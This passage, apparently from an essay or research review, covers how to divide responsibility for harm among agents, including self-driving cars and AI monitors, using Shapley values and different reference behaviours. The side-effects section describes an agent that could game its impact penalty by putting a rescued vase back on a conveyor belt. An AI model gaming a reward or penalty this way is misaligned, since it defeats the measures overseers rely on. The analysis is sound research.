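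In another of their examples, three accident victims each need help from a different person. Four bystanders arrive one after another. The first and third help, but the second and fourth do not, and a victim dies. Baier and colleagues assign all the responsibility to the fourth bystander, who knew that her help would save the last victim. But this does not follow from their definition. When the second bystander arrived, she and the third could also have guaranteed that everyone survived. Including this possibility gives the fourth bystander a share of two thirds and the second and third one sixth each, even though the third helped.

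Asking what someone could have guaranteed does not clear driver 1 either. Only the two drivers together could have guaranteed a safe pass, so each still has a share of one half. To clear driver 1, we have to consider what the drivers could reasonably expect. If both could expect oncoming traffic to keep right, swerving right looked safest to each beforehand. This again gives us a fixed reference profile, under which driver 1's share is zero and driver 2's is one.

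### Limiting the actions to those a duty required

We can also restrict the actions available to each outsider:

$$v(S) = \min_{x_j \in X_j,\; j \notin S} H(a_S,\, x_{N \setminus S})$$

Xⱼ is the set of actions we are willing to consider for contributor j. If it includes everything j could have done, we have the unrestricted best-action reference. If each contributor's set contains only one action, we have a fixed profile. Research on self-driving cars often uses sets between these extremes by restricting the cars to policies considered safe.

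If we allow only lawful actions, the driver who could have avoided the accident at the stop sign only by speeding is no longer responsible for it. The nine people with extinguishers are still responsible, because using one is legal. B's share in the shared service also remains 6.67, because B could lawfully have sent nothing.

We can clear B by again treating a compliant act as its own reference. The bystanders at the fire may be different, since some legal systems require people to help in an emergency when they can do so safely. If they have such a duty, the arsonist and the nine bystanders each have a share of one tenth; otherwise the arsonist's share is 1.

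## Default policies for AI agents that must always act

A self-driving car is traveling at 20 meters per second, with a truck 15 meters behind it at the same speed. A stalled car blocks the lane 60 meters ahead. The self-driving car brakes as hard as it can, slowing by 8 meters per second every second. The truck driver starts braking a second later, slows by only 5 meters per second every second, and hits the self-driving car from behind.

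We could find the self-driving car's contribution by asking what would have happened if it had done nothing, provided we first define "nothing". A moving car will go on moving in some way, and its software could treat several different behaviors as doing nothing. Suppose the harm is the square of the speed difference in the first collision. We treat the car as the only contributor and assume that the truck driver always reacts the same way to the car's braking.

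| Reference for the car | First collision | Harm under the reference | Car's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep its speed | hits the stalled car at 20 m/s | 400 | −270 |
| coast, losing 1 m/s every second | hits the stalled car at 16.7 m/s | 280 | −150 |
| brake as hard as possible | truck hits it 11.4 m/s faster | 130 | 0 |
| brake half as hard | none | 0 | 130 |

Any of three actions could be the car's default. Keeping speed requires no new command, coasting requires no pedal, and hard braking may be what the car does automatically when its software fails. The car gets credit for reducing the harm if the default is keeping speed or coasting, and neither credit nor blame if it is hard braking. It bears the whole harm only if the default is braking half as hard, which would have stopped it 10 meters short of the stalled car and left the truck 5 meters to spare.

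Other agents have the same problem. A program that holds a chemical reactor at a steady temperature adjusts a cooling valve many times a minute. If the program stops sending commands, the valve may stay where it is, spring open or spring shut, depending on its design.

An agent moving money between accounts may have withdrawn it from one but not yet deposited it in the other. Stopping there leaves the money missing, but trying again is also risky. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Li's finding that leading AI agents wrongly repeated a request to change stored data in 56 to 74 percent of test runs in which the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

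In some workflows, staying silent counts as an action. For example, if a payment goes ahead unless a reviewing agent objects within ten minutes, an agent that stays silent has approved it.

For agents like these, someone has to write or calculate a default policy.

### A prescribed move for every road user

Many measures of responsibility assume that an agent could have chosen not to act. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) points out that this assumption fails in traffic, where not moving and not stopping both affect other people's safety. The paper instead uses the *move de rigueur*, a default action prescribed for each road user in a given situation. The defaults have to be consistent, meaning that nobody collides if everyone follows them. A road user that follows its default has no responsibility for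 what happens to the others.

George and colleagues then measure how far one agent's actual move restricts another's options. Their measure is called feasible action-space reduction, or FeAR:

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{n_j(\mu_i,\, a_{-i}) - n_j(a)}{n_j(\mu_i,\, a_{-i}) + \varepsilon}$$

Here nⱼ is the number of moves agent j could make without a collision. In the first term, agent i makes its default move μᵢ while all other agents make their actual moves. In the second, all agents, including i, make their actual moves. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and scores are clipped to the range from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means agent i left agent j no safe move. George and colleagues call agent i "assertive" toward j if the score is positive and "courteous" if it is negative.

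Their simplest example has two agents in a lane with one empty cell between them. In one step, an agent can stay put or move up to four cells. Agent 1, on the left, moves one cell right and fills the gap. Agent 2 can no longer move left, but it can still stay put or move one to four cells right, so it has five safe moves.

| Default for agent 1 | Agent 2's safe moves under the default | Agent 2's actual safe moves | Agent 1's score |
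|---|---|---|---|
| stay put | 6 | 5 | 0.17 |
| move one cell right | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| move two cells right | 4 | 5 | −0.25 |

So the same move is assertive if agents are supposed to stay put, neutral if they are supposed to creep forward, and courteous if they are supposed to keep up a good speed.

These scores count lost options rather than damage, so an agent can have a high score without any collision. George and colleagues suggest that after a collision the score indicates an agent's share of the responsibility. But the scores need not add up to any particular total, so we can't use them to divide the cost of the damage. In a harm game, it makes more sense to borrow only the default moves as the reference profile and apply the Shapley value to the actual harm.

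A weakness of the consistency requirement is that the defaults are safe only when everyone follows them. George and colleagues generated 10,000 random arrangements of four agents in a lane, with staying put as the default, and picked the one where the agents affected each other most. No agents collided in it, but if any of the three in front had stayed put, it would have caused a collision for every agent behind it.

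Calculating the Shapley value requires considering cases in which some agents act as they actually did while others follow their default. Suppose car A drives ahead of car B at the same speed and nothing goes wrong. If the default is to stay put, then in the coalition containing only B, B drives into a stationary A, which we count as a harm of 1. Every other coalition is harmless. B's share is then ½ and A's is −½, although there was no accident. If the default is to keep speed, both shares are zero.

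### From grid cells to moving traffic

Real vehicles move continuously rather than from cell to cell, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) treats an action as an acceleration of any strength and direction, held constant for a short time. It measures how much of an agent's range of possible accelerations is safe, instead of counting safe moves. It divides the range into small blocks and counts a block as safe only if no acceleration in it leads to a collision.

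The simplest default in this version is to keep the same speed and direction, by analogy with Newton's first law of motion. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot scores 0.3 because it takes away 30 percent of the pedestrian's safe options, and the pedestrian scores −0.1 because they give the robot 10 percent more safe options.

Under this default, slowing down can count against an agent. When two agents' paths cross, the first agent scores 0.1 if it slows down and −0.2 if it speeds up, because speeding up gets it out of the way sooner. George and colleagues note that this conflicts with people's tendency to blame whoever sped up.

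George and colleagues also suggest using the scores to divide repair costs. In another example, a following car speeds up while the car in front brakes lightly, and the two collide. The follower has removed half of the leader's safe options, and the leader has removed a fifth of the follower's. For the damage to the leader, they hold the two cars equally responsible. For the damage to the follower, they assign 0.8 to the follower and 0.2 to the leader. Both divisions assume that each car should have kept its speed but, as they acknowledge, we usually expect a driver to slow down behind a slower car.

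An example with three pedestrians shows how much the default matters. One pedestrian walks toward a pair. The pair splits up, one stepping right and the other left, and the single pedestrian slows down. If the norm is to hold one's course, all three count as courteous. If the norm is for everyone to move left, the member of the pair who stepped right counts as assertive, because that step blocked the space the single pedestrian should have had.

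George and colleagues describe three ways to understand a *move de rigueur*. In law, it is a move for which nobody could blame the agent. In psychology, it is the fast, intuitive reaction. In engineering, it is the fail-safe action the designers programmed. They would like to design defaults that fit all three descriptions, which they call an open challenge.

The descriptions can easily pick out different actions. In the case with the truck, the fail-safe action might be to brake as hard as possible, which gives the self-driving car a share of 0. A surprised driver's first reaction might be to lift a foot off the accelerator, which gives it −150. A court might expect a careful driver to brake only as hard as necessary, which gives it 130. These are three of the references we have already met (a designer's default, usual behavior and compliance with a norm), so we still have to choose among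 them even if we give them one name.

Writing a default for every traffic situation would also take a lot of work. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that prescribe a "proper response" for each vehicle, could supply the defaults. Under those rules, a vehicle that departs from its proper response is responsible for a resulting collision. George and colleagues object that some departures help other road users. If we instead use the proper response as the default, a helpful departure gets a negative score.

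### When two agents block the same options

FeAR replaces one agent's action at a time, as difference rewards do, so it can miss agents that block the same options. Suppose two cars accelerate from opposite sides toward a stationary one. The stationary car has no safe option left, but each moving car scores zero because the other would have hit the stationary car anyway.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by replacing the actions of a whole group at once. They return to the grid, where a robot now crosses the path of seven pedestrians and everyone's default is to stay put. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. Each scores zero alone, but the pair has a positive score. The robot restricts three of the seven pedestrians when judged only individually,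 and all seven when also judged as a member of groups.

George and colleagues distinguish agents that restrict someone on their own, agents that do so only together, and agents whose actions make a difference only because others have already restricted that person. They rank the agents in tiers, with single agents and the smallest groups that have an effect above agents that merely add to someone else's restriction.

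The agreement between this ranking and one based on Shapley values ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for the eight agents in the robot scene, where 1 means identical rankings. Rankings based on individual scores agreed with the Shapley rankings much less consistently, with values from 0.22 to 1.00 for the six agents where a comparison was possible.

In further simulations of three kinds of scene, with 250 cases of each, group effects were strongest when agents crossed an intersection aggressively and weakest when they moved at random. The effects also faded as the other agents got farther away. Replacing one agent at a time is therefore least reliable in crowded, fast-moving scenes.

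The tiers show who restricted whom, but not how large each agent's penalty should be. George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values to set penalties once the tiers have identified the agents involved. Calculating these values requires the outcomes for many more groups, all of which depend on the same default. A pedestrian who stood still in the robot's path would have a score of zero in any group.

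### A safer version of what the agent already does

An alternative to writing the default by hand is to calculate it. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train simulated self-driving cars to merge onto a highway among human-driven ones. At each step, a car can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or keep its speed. Keeping speed would be the obvious no-op, but Teng and colleagues instead compare each car with a safe reference policy, which they derive from its current policy π:

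$$\pi^{\text{safe}}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\, e^{-\beta \rho(a)}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a')\, e^{-\beta \rho(a')}}$$

ρ(a) is the predicted danger of action a, and β sets how strongly danger counts. The formula lowers the probability of dangerous actions and raises that of safer ones. It solves a trade-off between keeping the policy's average danger low and staying close to what the car does now. Teng and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

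CARGO estimates the danger of an action by using a generative model to produce eight possible futures, each five steps long. It adds up the safety costs in each future and averages the two worst totals. A car's responsibility for an action is the amount by which the action's danger exceeds the average danger under the safe reference policy, or zero if it doesn't. The full version calculates responsibility separately for each vehicle affected, so a car can't offset extra danger to one vehicle by reducing the danger to another. It then weights the results by how strongly the car influences each vehicle and averages them over the run.

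We can illustrate the calculation with invented numbers for three actions and one affected vehicle, setting β to 1 as Teng and colleagues do.

| Action | Danger | Current probability | Probability under the safe policy | Responsibility if the car does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed up | 3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 2.17 |
| keep speed | 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| slow down | 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0 |

The average danger is 2.1 under the current policy and 0.83 under the safe one. If β were zero, the safe policy would be the same as the current one, which is the usual-behavior reference. If β were very large, the car would almost always slow down, as under the best-action reference. Intermediate values give a compromise between the two. Teng and colleagues prove that the predicted danger never rises as β increases.

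The compromise keeps some of the faults of usual behavior. Suppose a more reckless car speeds up 98 percent of the time and takes each of its other actions 1 percent of the time. The average danger under its safe policy is 2.40, so its responsibility for speeding up is only 0.60, compared with 2.17 for the less reckless car.

Ignoring negative values causes a different problem. A car that followed the safe policy exactly would still speed up 12 percent of the time and keep its speed 46 percent of the time. It would receive some responsibility each time, and slowing down would never cancel any of it, so its average would be 0.35 per step. In a harm game, conduct that matches the reference gets a zero share, so to use this policy as the reference, we would have to keep the negative values.

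Teng and colleagues tested CARGO on merging in dense traffic, with eight to ten vehicles. With CARGO, all the cars on the ramp merged without a collision in 31 percent of runs, compared with 18.7 percent for the best competing method. Training was less effective when they assigned the same responsibility to every car. The share of runs in which all the ramp cars merged without a collision fell to 13 percent, and the average speed fell from 22 to 14 meters per second.

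Another test checked whether CARGO could identify which vehicles influence each other. Vehicle B sometimes copied A, and C sometimes copied B, while all three often followed a shared preference that CARGO could not observe. When B and C copied 20 percent of the time, CARGO found both real influences and reported each false one at most 1 percent of the time. When they copied 10 percent of the time, it found the real ones in over 90 percent of cases but falsely reported a direct influence of A on C in 68 percent. This error could make A responsible for danger to C that A did not create.

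These results concern driving performance and influence. They do not show whether the responsibility measure identifies the car that caused a particular crash, which an investigator would also want to know.

### Baselines for measuring side effects

Researchers faced the problem of defaults earlier, when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Their methods penalize an agent for changing the world, so they need a baseline for how the world would otherwise have been. Three baselines are common, and we can compare them with an invented example. An agent opens a valve at nine o'clock to fill a tank. It fails to close the valve at ten, and 100 liters of water end up on the floor, 30 of them from a leaking roof.

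| Baseline | Water on the floor in the baseline | Water attributed to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| the starting state, at nine | 0 liters | 100 liters |
| the agent never acts | 30 liters | 70 liters |
| the agent does nothing from ten o'clock on | 100 liters | 0 liters |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use because it requires no simulation, but it counts every natural change as a side effect, as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes. Here, the roof would count as the agent's side effect. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes how such a baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo changes made by other people and the environment.

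If the default is that the agent never acts, we get a sensible answer for the tank, but we have to simulate the world without the agent. In a chaotic environment, that world can turn out differently each time, so *SafeLife 1.0* compares many runs with the agent to many without it.

In training, this baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own work. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off and break, and an agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so once the agent has its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

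The third baseline, stepwise inaction, prevents this by starting the comparison from the previous moment instead of the beginning, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains. By then the vase is already safe, and doing nothing keeps it safe. But an agent should sometimes undo its own actions, such as by closing a valve it opened. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) objects that stepwise inaction removes the incentive to undo an action in both cases. In the tank example, it also excuses the agent completely, because by ten o'clock doing nothing was enough to cause the flood.

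If an agent driving a car around a bend does nothing, the car leaves the road. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that when doing nothing is the default, the agent isn't penalized for any damage that doing nothing would also cause. It suggests a better default, such as following the road, but notes that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* also stresses that inaction isn't always a safe policy.

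More recent work has not settled on a replacement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because it guarantees that not acting carries no penalty. We would not want that guarantee for the monitor M. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves a different part of the method. It builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that greatly change what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Its method adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation instead of fixing it in advance, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

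### Shutdown, older versions, people and published rules

Several other defaults are possible for AI agents. They differ in who sets them, whether we can simulate them and whether they are safe in themselves:

| Default | Who sets it | Can we simulate it? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Move de rigueur* | a traffic authority or the investigator | yes, in a traffic model | only if the others follow theirs too |
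| CARGO's safe policy | the training team, starting from the car's own habits | yes, with a learned model of danger | safer than the current policy, if the predictions are right |
| Doing nothing from now on | the designer of the no-op | usually | not for a car on a bend |
| Shutdown | the manufacturer or operator | usually | depends on the moment and the procedure |
| Earlier model version | the developer | yes, if the developer kept it | it may have faults of its own |
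| Human operator | whoever assigns the person and the time to take over | only with test subjects or a model of the person | often not at short notice |
| Published behavior rules | the developer | only through someone's interpretation | depends on the rules and the interpretation |
| Default fixed by contract | the parties to the contract | yes, if the contract names an exact action | it limits new commitments but may do too little |

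The result of a shutdown, which seems like the natural inactive state for software, depends on when and how it happens. If we shut down the payment agent before it starts, no money moves, but if we shut it down halfway through, the money is missing from both accounts. Cutting the power to a car at 20 meters per second is dangerous, whereas an orderly shutdown would first bring it to a stop at the roadside. However, an orderly shutdown is itself a policy that someone has to write. A silent monitor like M stays silent when it is shut down, so its share remains zero.

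An earlier version of the model is a useful reference for checking whether an update made things worse, but it is less suitable for dividing a whole loss. Suppose five updates raised agent A's traffic in the shared service from 40 to 60 requests, 4 requests per update, while B sent 40 and the monitor stayed silent throughout. The current version is responsible for only 4 of the 20 units of loss when compared with the previous version, but for all 20 when compared with the original. A developer that chooses the reference version therefore also chooses how much of the loss is assigned to its agent, and frequent small updates make each new version look almost harmless.

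People who want to know whether an agent did worse than a person would have can compare it with a human operator. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal for such a comparison. The agent can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so.

This default includes the time a person needs to take over. Suppose the self-driving car keeps its speed for two seconds while a human operator takes control, and the operator then brakes as hard as possible. The car hits the stalled car at 8.9 meters per second, causing a harm of 80. Since the actual harm was 130, the self-driving car's share is 50. If the operator had been ready at once and had braked half as hard, there would have been no collision, and the self-driving car's share would be 130. If the operator needed three seconds, the car would hit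 the stalled car at full speed, and the self-driving car's share would be −270. No human could take over every decision of an agent that makes thousands a minute, so the agent would be compared with a system that mostly waits.

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Following such a document could also serve as the reference behavior. This would be a form of norm compliance in which the developer writes the norm. Its main advantage is that anyone can read the document, including the people harmed.

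No document can list the right action for every situation, so someone has to interpret it. Suppose the rules require M to prevent damage but to leave major decisions to people. One reader might conclude that M should have throttled the traffic, and another that it should have alerted an engineer. If the engineer responds half the time, M's share is 10 on the first reading and 5 on the second, as in the earlier table of possible rules. An investigator could ask a model to act as the document directs, but a model of the same kind as M might stay silent again, which would make M's share zero. The developer may also have contributed to the harm, in which case it has written its own reference.

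A contract can prevent one side from choosing the default after the event. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of an agent's actions, assigns a safe default to each action an agent might intend. The default is the action that serves the same purpose while committing the outside world to as little as possible. If the agent intends to send an email, the default might be to save a draft. The contract fixes the default before anyone knows the price, so the operator can't pick the one that gives the lowest price.

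This approach works best for agents that do too much. It helps little with omissions because the default depends on what the agent intended. If M never intended to intervene, its least committal default is to stay silent.

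## Justifying a reference and reporting how much depends on it

Every reference behavior considered so far gives someone an unreasonable share in some case. We may not have found the right reference yet, or "How much harm did this contributor do?" may be incomplete without a reference, just as "How far is Lyon?" is incomplete without a starting point.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, take the second view. They start from a common philosophical definition, in which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, which whoever asks the question has to name. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, or zero if the default would have been no better. They compare this to asking whether a treatment is effective, which also requires saying what the treatment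 is compared with.

### One death, several defaults

In their main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues consider four deaths:

- A doctor gives treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, this did no harm, because treatment 1 never kills anyone.
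- The guidelines require treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing. The natural default is treatment 1, so the doctor did harm.
- A passing bystander with no duty to the patient gives nothing. The natural default is no treatment, so the bystander did no harm.
- A doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient has the allergic reaction. This did no harm if the default is what the guidelines require, but it did if the default is no treatment.

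Their model also lets us calculate the size of the harm. If a death counts as 1, the harm is the probability that this patient would have survived under the default.

| What the patient received before dying | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| treatment 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The negligent doctor and the bystander did the same thing, but the doctor's harm is 0.6 and the bystander's is 0.

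Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to the practitioner and offer no method for making it. In a harm game, their default action is one contributor's entry in the reference profile r. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise measures the expected harm of an AI system's decisions against an explicit default decision.

### A default level of welfare

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that measuring harm against a default action makes the default harmless by definition. They argue that if the guidelines prescribe a drug, prescribing it is the obvious default, yet a doctor who follows them clearly harms a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction.

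*Quantifying Harm* (2022) adds a measure of size to a definition of harm based on a default level of welfare. Under that definition, an act harms someone if the person ends up below the default and choosing the act over some available alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. Suppose the customary tip on a restaurant bill is $20. A guest who has only $5 and leaves $1 harms the waiter by $4, because $5 was the most the guest could have left. If the guest had $30 and still left $1, the harm would be $19. Where nobody expects tips, the default is zero and the guest does no harm.

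The two accounts give different figures for the treatments. I calculated the 46 percent using the method of Beckers and colleagues, with being cured as the default level of welfare.

| Policy for all patients | Patients harmed, with no treatment as the default action | Patients harmed, with being cured as the default welfare |
|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0% | 46% |
| treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

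Treatment 1 leaves 20 percent of patients to die, and treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of them, which gives the 16 percent. Treatment 2 also has a death rate of 20 percent, and Beckers and colleagues count all of these deaths as harm. They include the 4 percent of patients who would have died whatever the doctor did, on the grounds that the drug killed them before the disease could. If they left those patients out, the two treatments would be equally harmful.

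Beckers and colleagues call "no treatment" a highly problematic default, because a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody and so seem preferable to one that used treatment 2. Richens and colleagues, however, subtract harm, multiplied by a factor λ, from the expected utility, which here is the patient's chance of survival. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so they would leave patients untreated only if λ is above 3. The objection still has force, because they use values of 10 and 100 in a drug-dosing example, where they consider a relatively large λ appropriate. With either value, they would leave patients untreated if treatment 1 were unavailable.

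Richens and colleagues reply that doctors usually measure a drug's harm against a placebo. If another drug would have saved a patient, we say that the first drug was less effective, not that it was harmful. As for the allergic patient, they say that a default is only a point of comparison, so nobody has to choose the treatment in the guidelines. An act trivially does no harm compared with itself. I think this answers the objection, but if the guidelines don't determine the default, someone who wants a particular verdict can choose the default that gives it.

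Another of their examples matters more for harm games. Alice could give Bob a golf club but isn't obliged to, and doesn't. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding the club. To say that Eve harmed Bob, we have to set his default welfare above his welfare after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because she could have prevented the robbery. A single default level for Bob can't clear Alice without also clearing Eve. With default actions, we can say that Eve should not have robbed him and that Alice could keep her club.

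The shared service has the same problem. If the default is that users suffer no loss, then M, the owner and any engineer with the password all did harm by failing to stop the traffic. Beckers and colleagues leave the list of available acts to whoever builds the model, so we could take "stop the traffic" off the engineers' list, but that amounts to choosing a default action for them. A harm game needs a reference for each contributor, so I think default actions suit it better.

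*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm only between pairs of actions, which might avoid the need for a default. But *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique of such measures, warns that they can rank treatments in a circle. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient. The first type lives 3 years on drug X, 2 on drug Y and 1 on drug Z. The second lives 2 years on X, 1 on Y and 3 on Z, and the third lives 1 year on X, 3 on Y and 2 on Z. Two thirds of patients then do worse on Y than on X, two thirds do worse on Z than on Y, and two thirds do worse on X than on Z.

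### Is a norm in the reference circular?

Another objection to the norm-compliance reference is that it seems circular. We decide that A broke its quota and M neglected its duty, and write the quota and the duty into the reference. The calculation then assigns the loss to A and M, which looks like the verdict we started with.

The calculation does more than repeat that verdict, because the shares don't depend only on which rules were broken. If M's throttle could have prevented only half of the loss, A and M would have broken the same rules as before, but their shares would be 15 and 5 instead of 10 and 10. With a broken throttle, M's share was zero. The nurse who forgot to give a deadly drug had a negative share, despite neglecting a duty.

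The calculation adds the most information when several contributors break the rules. In the earlier case where B's quota was 30, all three contributors broke a rule, and their shares were 8.33, 3.33 and 8.33. The rules alone don't determine these shares, which also depend on the capacity of the service, what each contributor did and what each coalition would have caused.

A norm such as "do not contribute to an overload" would make the reference circular, but a quota of 40 does not, because we can check it by counting requests.

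The calculation doesn't show whether a norm should be in the reference. This matters because people give weight even to bad norms. In five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants, *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* found that people judged agents to be more causal when the agents violated norms that were silly or unrelated to the outcome.

A harm game filters out norms that are unrelated to the loss. If B breaks a rule about how to number its requests, complying would not have changed the loss, so the violation adds nothing to B's share. But as we saw with B's quota, the game doesn't filter out an unreasonable norm that affects the traffic, so whoever puts a norm into the reference has to defend it separately. The seriousness of each breach also has to be judged separately.

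### Choosing the reference for the question

Merrick and Taly recommend starting with a contrastive question of the form "Why this rather than that?" If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it did not get an A−. The right comparison is then with essays that got an A− rather than with all essays. Watson similarly argues that different reference distributions are correct for different questions, some about a model and others about the system it describes.

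We can match the references for a harm game to questions in the same way:

| Question | Suitable reference | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What did each contributor's activity physically add? | absence, with a stated way of removing the contributor | omissions always get zero |
| Whose fault was the harm? | compliance with a norm | the norm may be unfair |
| What was different this time? | usual behavior | habitual wrongdoing gets zero |
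| Who could have prevented the harm? | best action, from a stated list of acts | the list may demand too much |
| Which charges will improve future conduct? | the conduct we want, fixed in advance | the other contributors' references also affect each contributor's incentives |

The last row needs some explanation. As with the fixed action in difference rewards, the choice of A's own reference doesn't affect the ranking of A's options, provided nobody rounds negative shares up to zero. The other contributors' references do affect A's incentives.

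Suppose A expects B to send 40 requests and M to stay silent. Under norm compliance, each request A sends above 40 adds half a unit to A's charge, because it adds to the loss only when M arrives before A. If M's reference were silence, each of these requests would add a full unit. Giving M a duty to throttle therefore halves A's charge for each extra request. Setting each reference to the conduct we want still has an advantage, because contributors that behave that way are charged nothing. But designers should calculate the charge for each contributor's main options, as well as for what it did last time.

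### A procedure for choosing and reporting

An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. State the question, and what will happen as a result of the answer.
2. Write down each contributor's reference and where it comes from before anyone calculates a share.
3. Use the same kind of reference for every contributor, or defend the exception without mentioning the shares it produces.
4. Check that all the contributors could have followed their references at the same time.
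5. Calculate the shares under each reference that someone could reasonably defend as an answer to the question.
6. Report every set of shares, the range for each contributor, and any conclusion that holds throughout.

To see why the third step matters, suppose an investigator takes A's reference from its logs and the other two from the rules. A's reference is then the 60 requests it sent, so A owes nothing and M owes the whole 20. An exception can be reasonable, such as for a new agent with no logs, but the investigator should explain it.

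References that are averages can easily fail the fourth step. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that there may be no possible input for which a model's output equals its average output. Similarly, suppose A and B share one access key and take turns, each sending 60 requests every other day. They average 30 each, but they have never both sent 30 on the same day. The combinations in which some contributors follow their references and others act as they actually did should also make sense, because the Shapley value uses them all.

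Reporting several sets of shares doesn't mean the method has failed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining models, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the canonical one. They cite a study in which switching from a baseline of zeros to an average baseline could reverse the sign of most features' shares.

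Some researchers already report a range. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scores image-explanation methods under three baselines. A standard method's scores ranged from 0.156 to 0.304, while those of the paper's own method varied by 0.032.

But shares can change with the reference even when scores stay stable. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that model physical systems, found that switching baselines had little effect on a score for the explanations' faithfulness but, for one sample, greatly changed the explanations themselves. A harm report should therefore give the range of the shares themselves.

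It should also separate this range from sampling error. Merrick and Taly calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the hour of the day in their bicycle model. It was −36 to 15 rentals with 100 reference records and 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. More records narrow an interval like this, but they would not narrow a range that comes from a disagreement about whether M should have throttled.

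### The procedure in the shared service

Suppose we want to decide who should pay for the loss of 20. We might exclude usual behavior because A can build up its own habit, and the standard agent because its 50 requests would break the quota of 40. Neither reason depends on the resulting shares. That leaves absence, norm compliance and best action as possible references.

| Contributor | Range under these three references | Range under all five references |
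|---|---|---|
| A | 6.67 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| B | 0 to 10 | −10 to 20 |
| M | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Under all three remaining references, the contributors together owe the full 20, A owes at least 6.67, and nobody owes more than A. How the other 13.33 is divided depends on the reference. If we keep all five references, we can say only that A and M each owe between zero and 10, and we can't say whether B should pay or be paid.

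The upper ends of the ranges can't all occur in the same set of shares, since three shares of 10 would add up to 30. That is one reason to report every set in full. Averaging the three sets gives 8.89, 5.56 and 5.56, but those averages aren't the answer to any of the questions in the earlier table.

We may not need to report a range if we ask a narrower question. If we ask only how to divide the loss among those who broke the rules, we use norm compliance as the reference, and the shares are 10, 0 and 10. We would then vary the reference only if the parties disputed what the rules required.

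### Who should set the reference

Merrick and Taly let the person who wants the explanation choose the references. This works for one student with one essay, but the parties to a harm often want different comparisons. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose diagnostic system misses a patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found the tumor. The family compares the death with what would have followed a human diagnosis. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy overall, and that only outcomes possible under that policy count.

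In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer's standard gives drivers ten seconds to take over, so the self-driving car steers into a safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, who is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. Bob says he could have swerved around the stationary car if his own car had alerted him.

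Beckers and colleagues assign a value of 1 to being unhurt, 0.5 to the injury from the fence and 0 to the worse injury. In a harm game with the self-driving car as the only contributor, the car's share is −0.5 if its reference is to do nothing, and 0.5 if its reference is to alert Bob and Bob is right about his driving. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is not meant to settle this disagreement. In their account, the manufacturer has limited the car to two options, so the alternatives in the model depend on the car's design.

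The people who suffered the harm need a say in the reference, even though they have no share in the game. If only the contributors had to agree, they would do best to choose a reference that leaves nothing to divide. For example, A, B and M could all accept the month-end habits, under which the service would have lost 20 anyway, and the users would then recover nothing.

For questions of fault, the law often determines who may choose the reference, and courts can reject an unreasonable standard. An operator that only wants to prevent the next overload can choose its own reference, since nobody has to pay based on it. For charges among AI agents, I would prefer a contract that fixes the reference before any incident, when the parties don't yet know whom it will favor. The service's users should be a party to that contract. If the company that runs M also sets the quotas, someone independent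 should decide disputes about the quotas.

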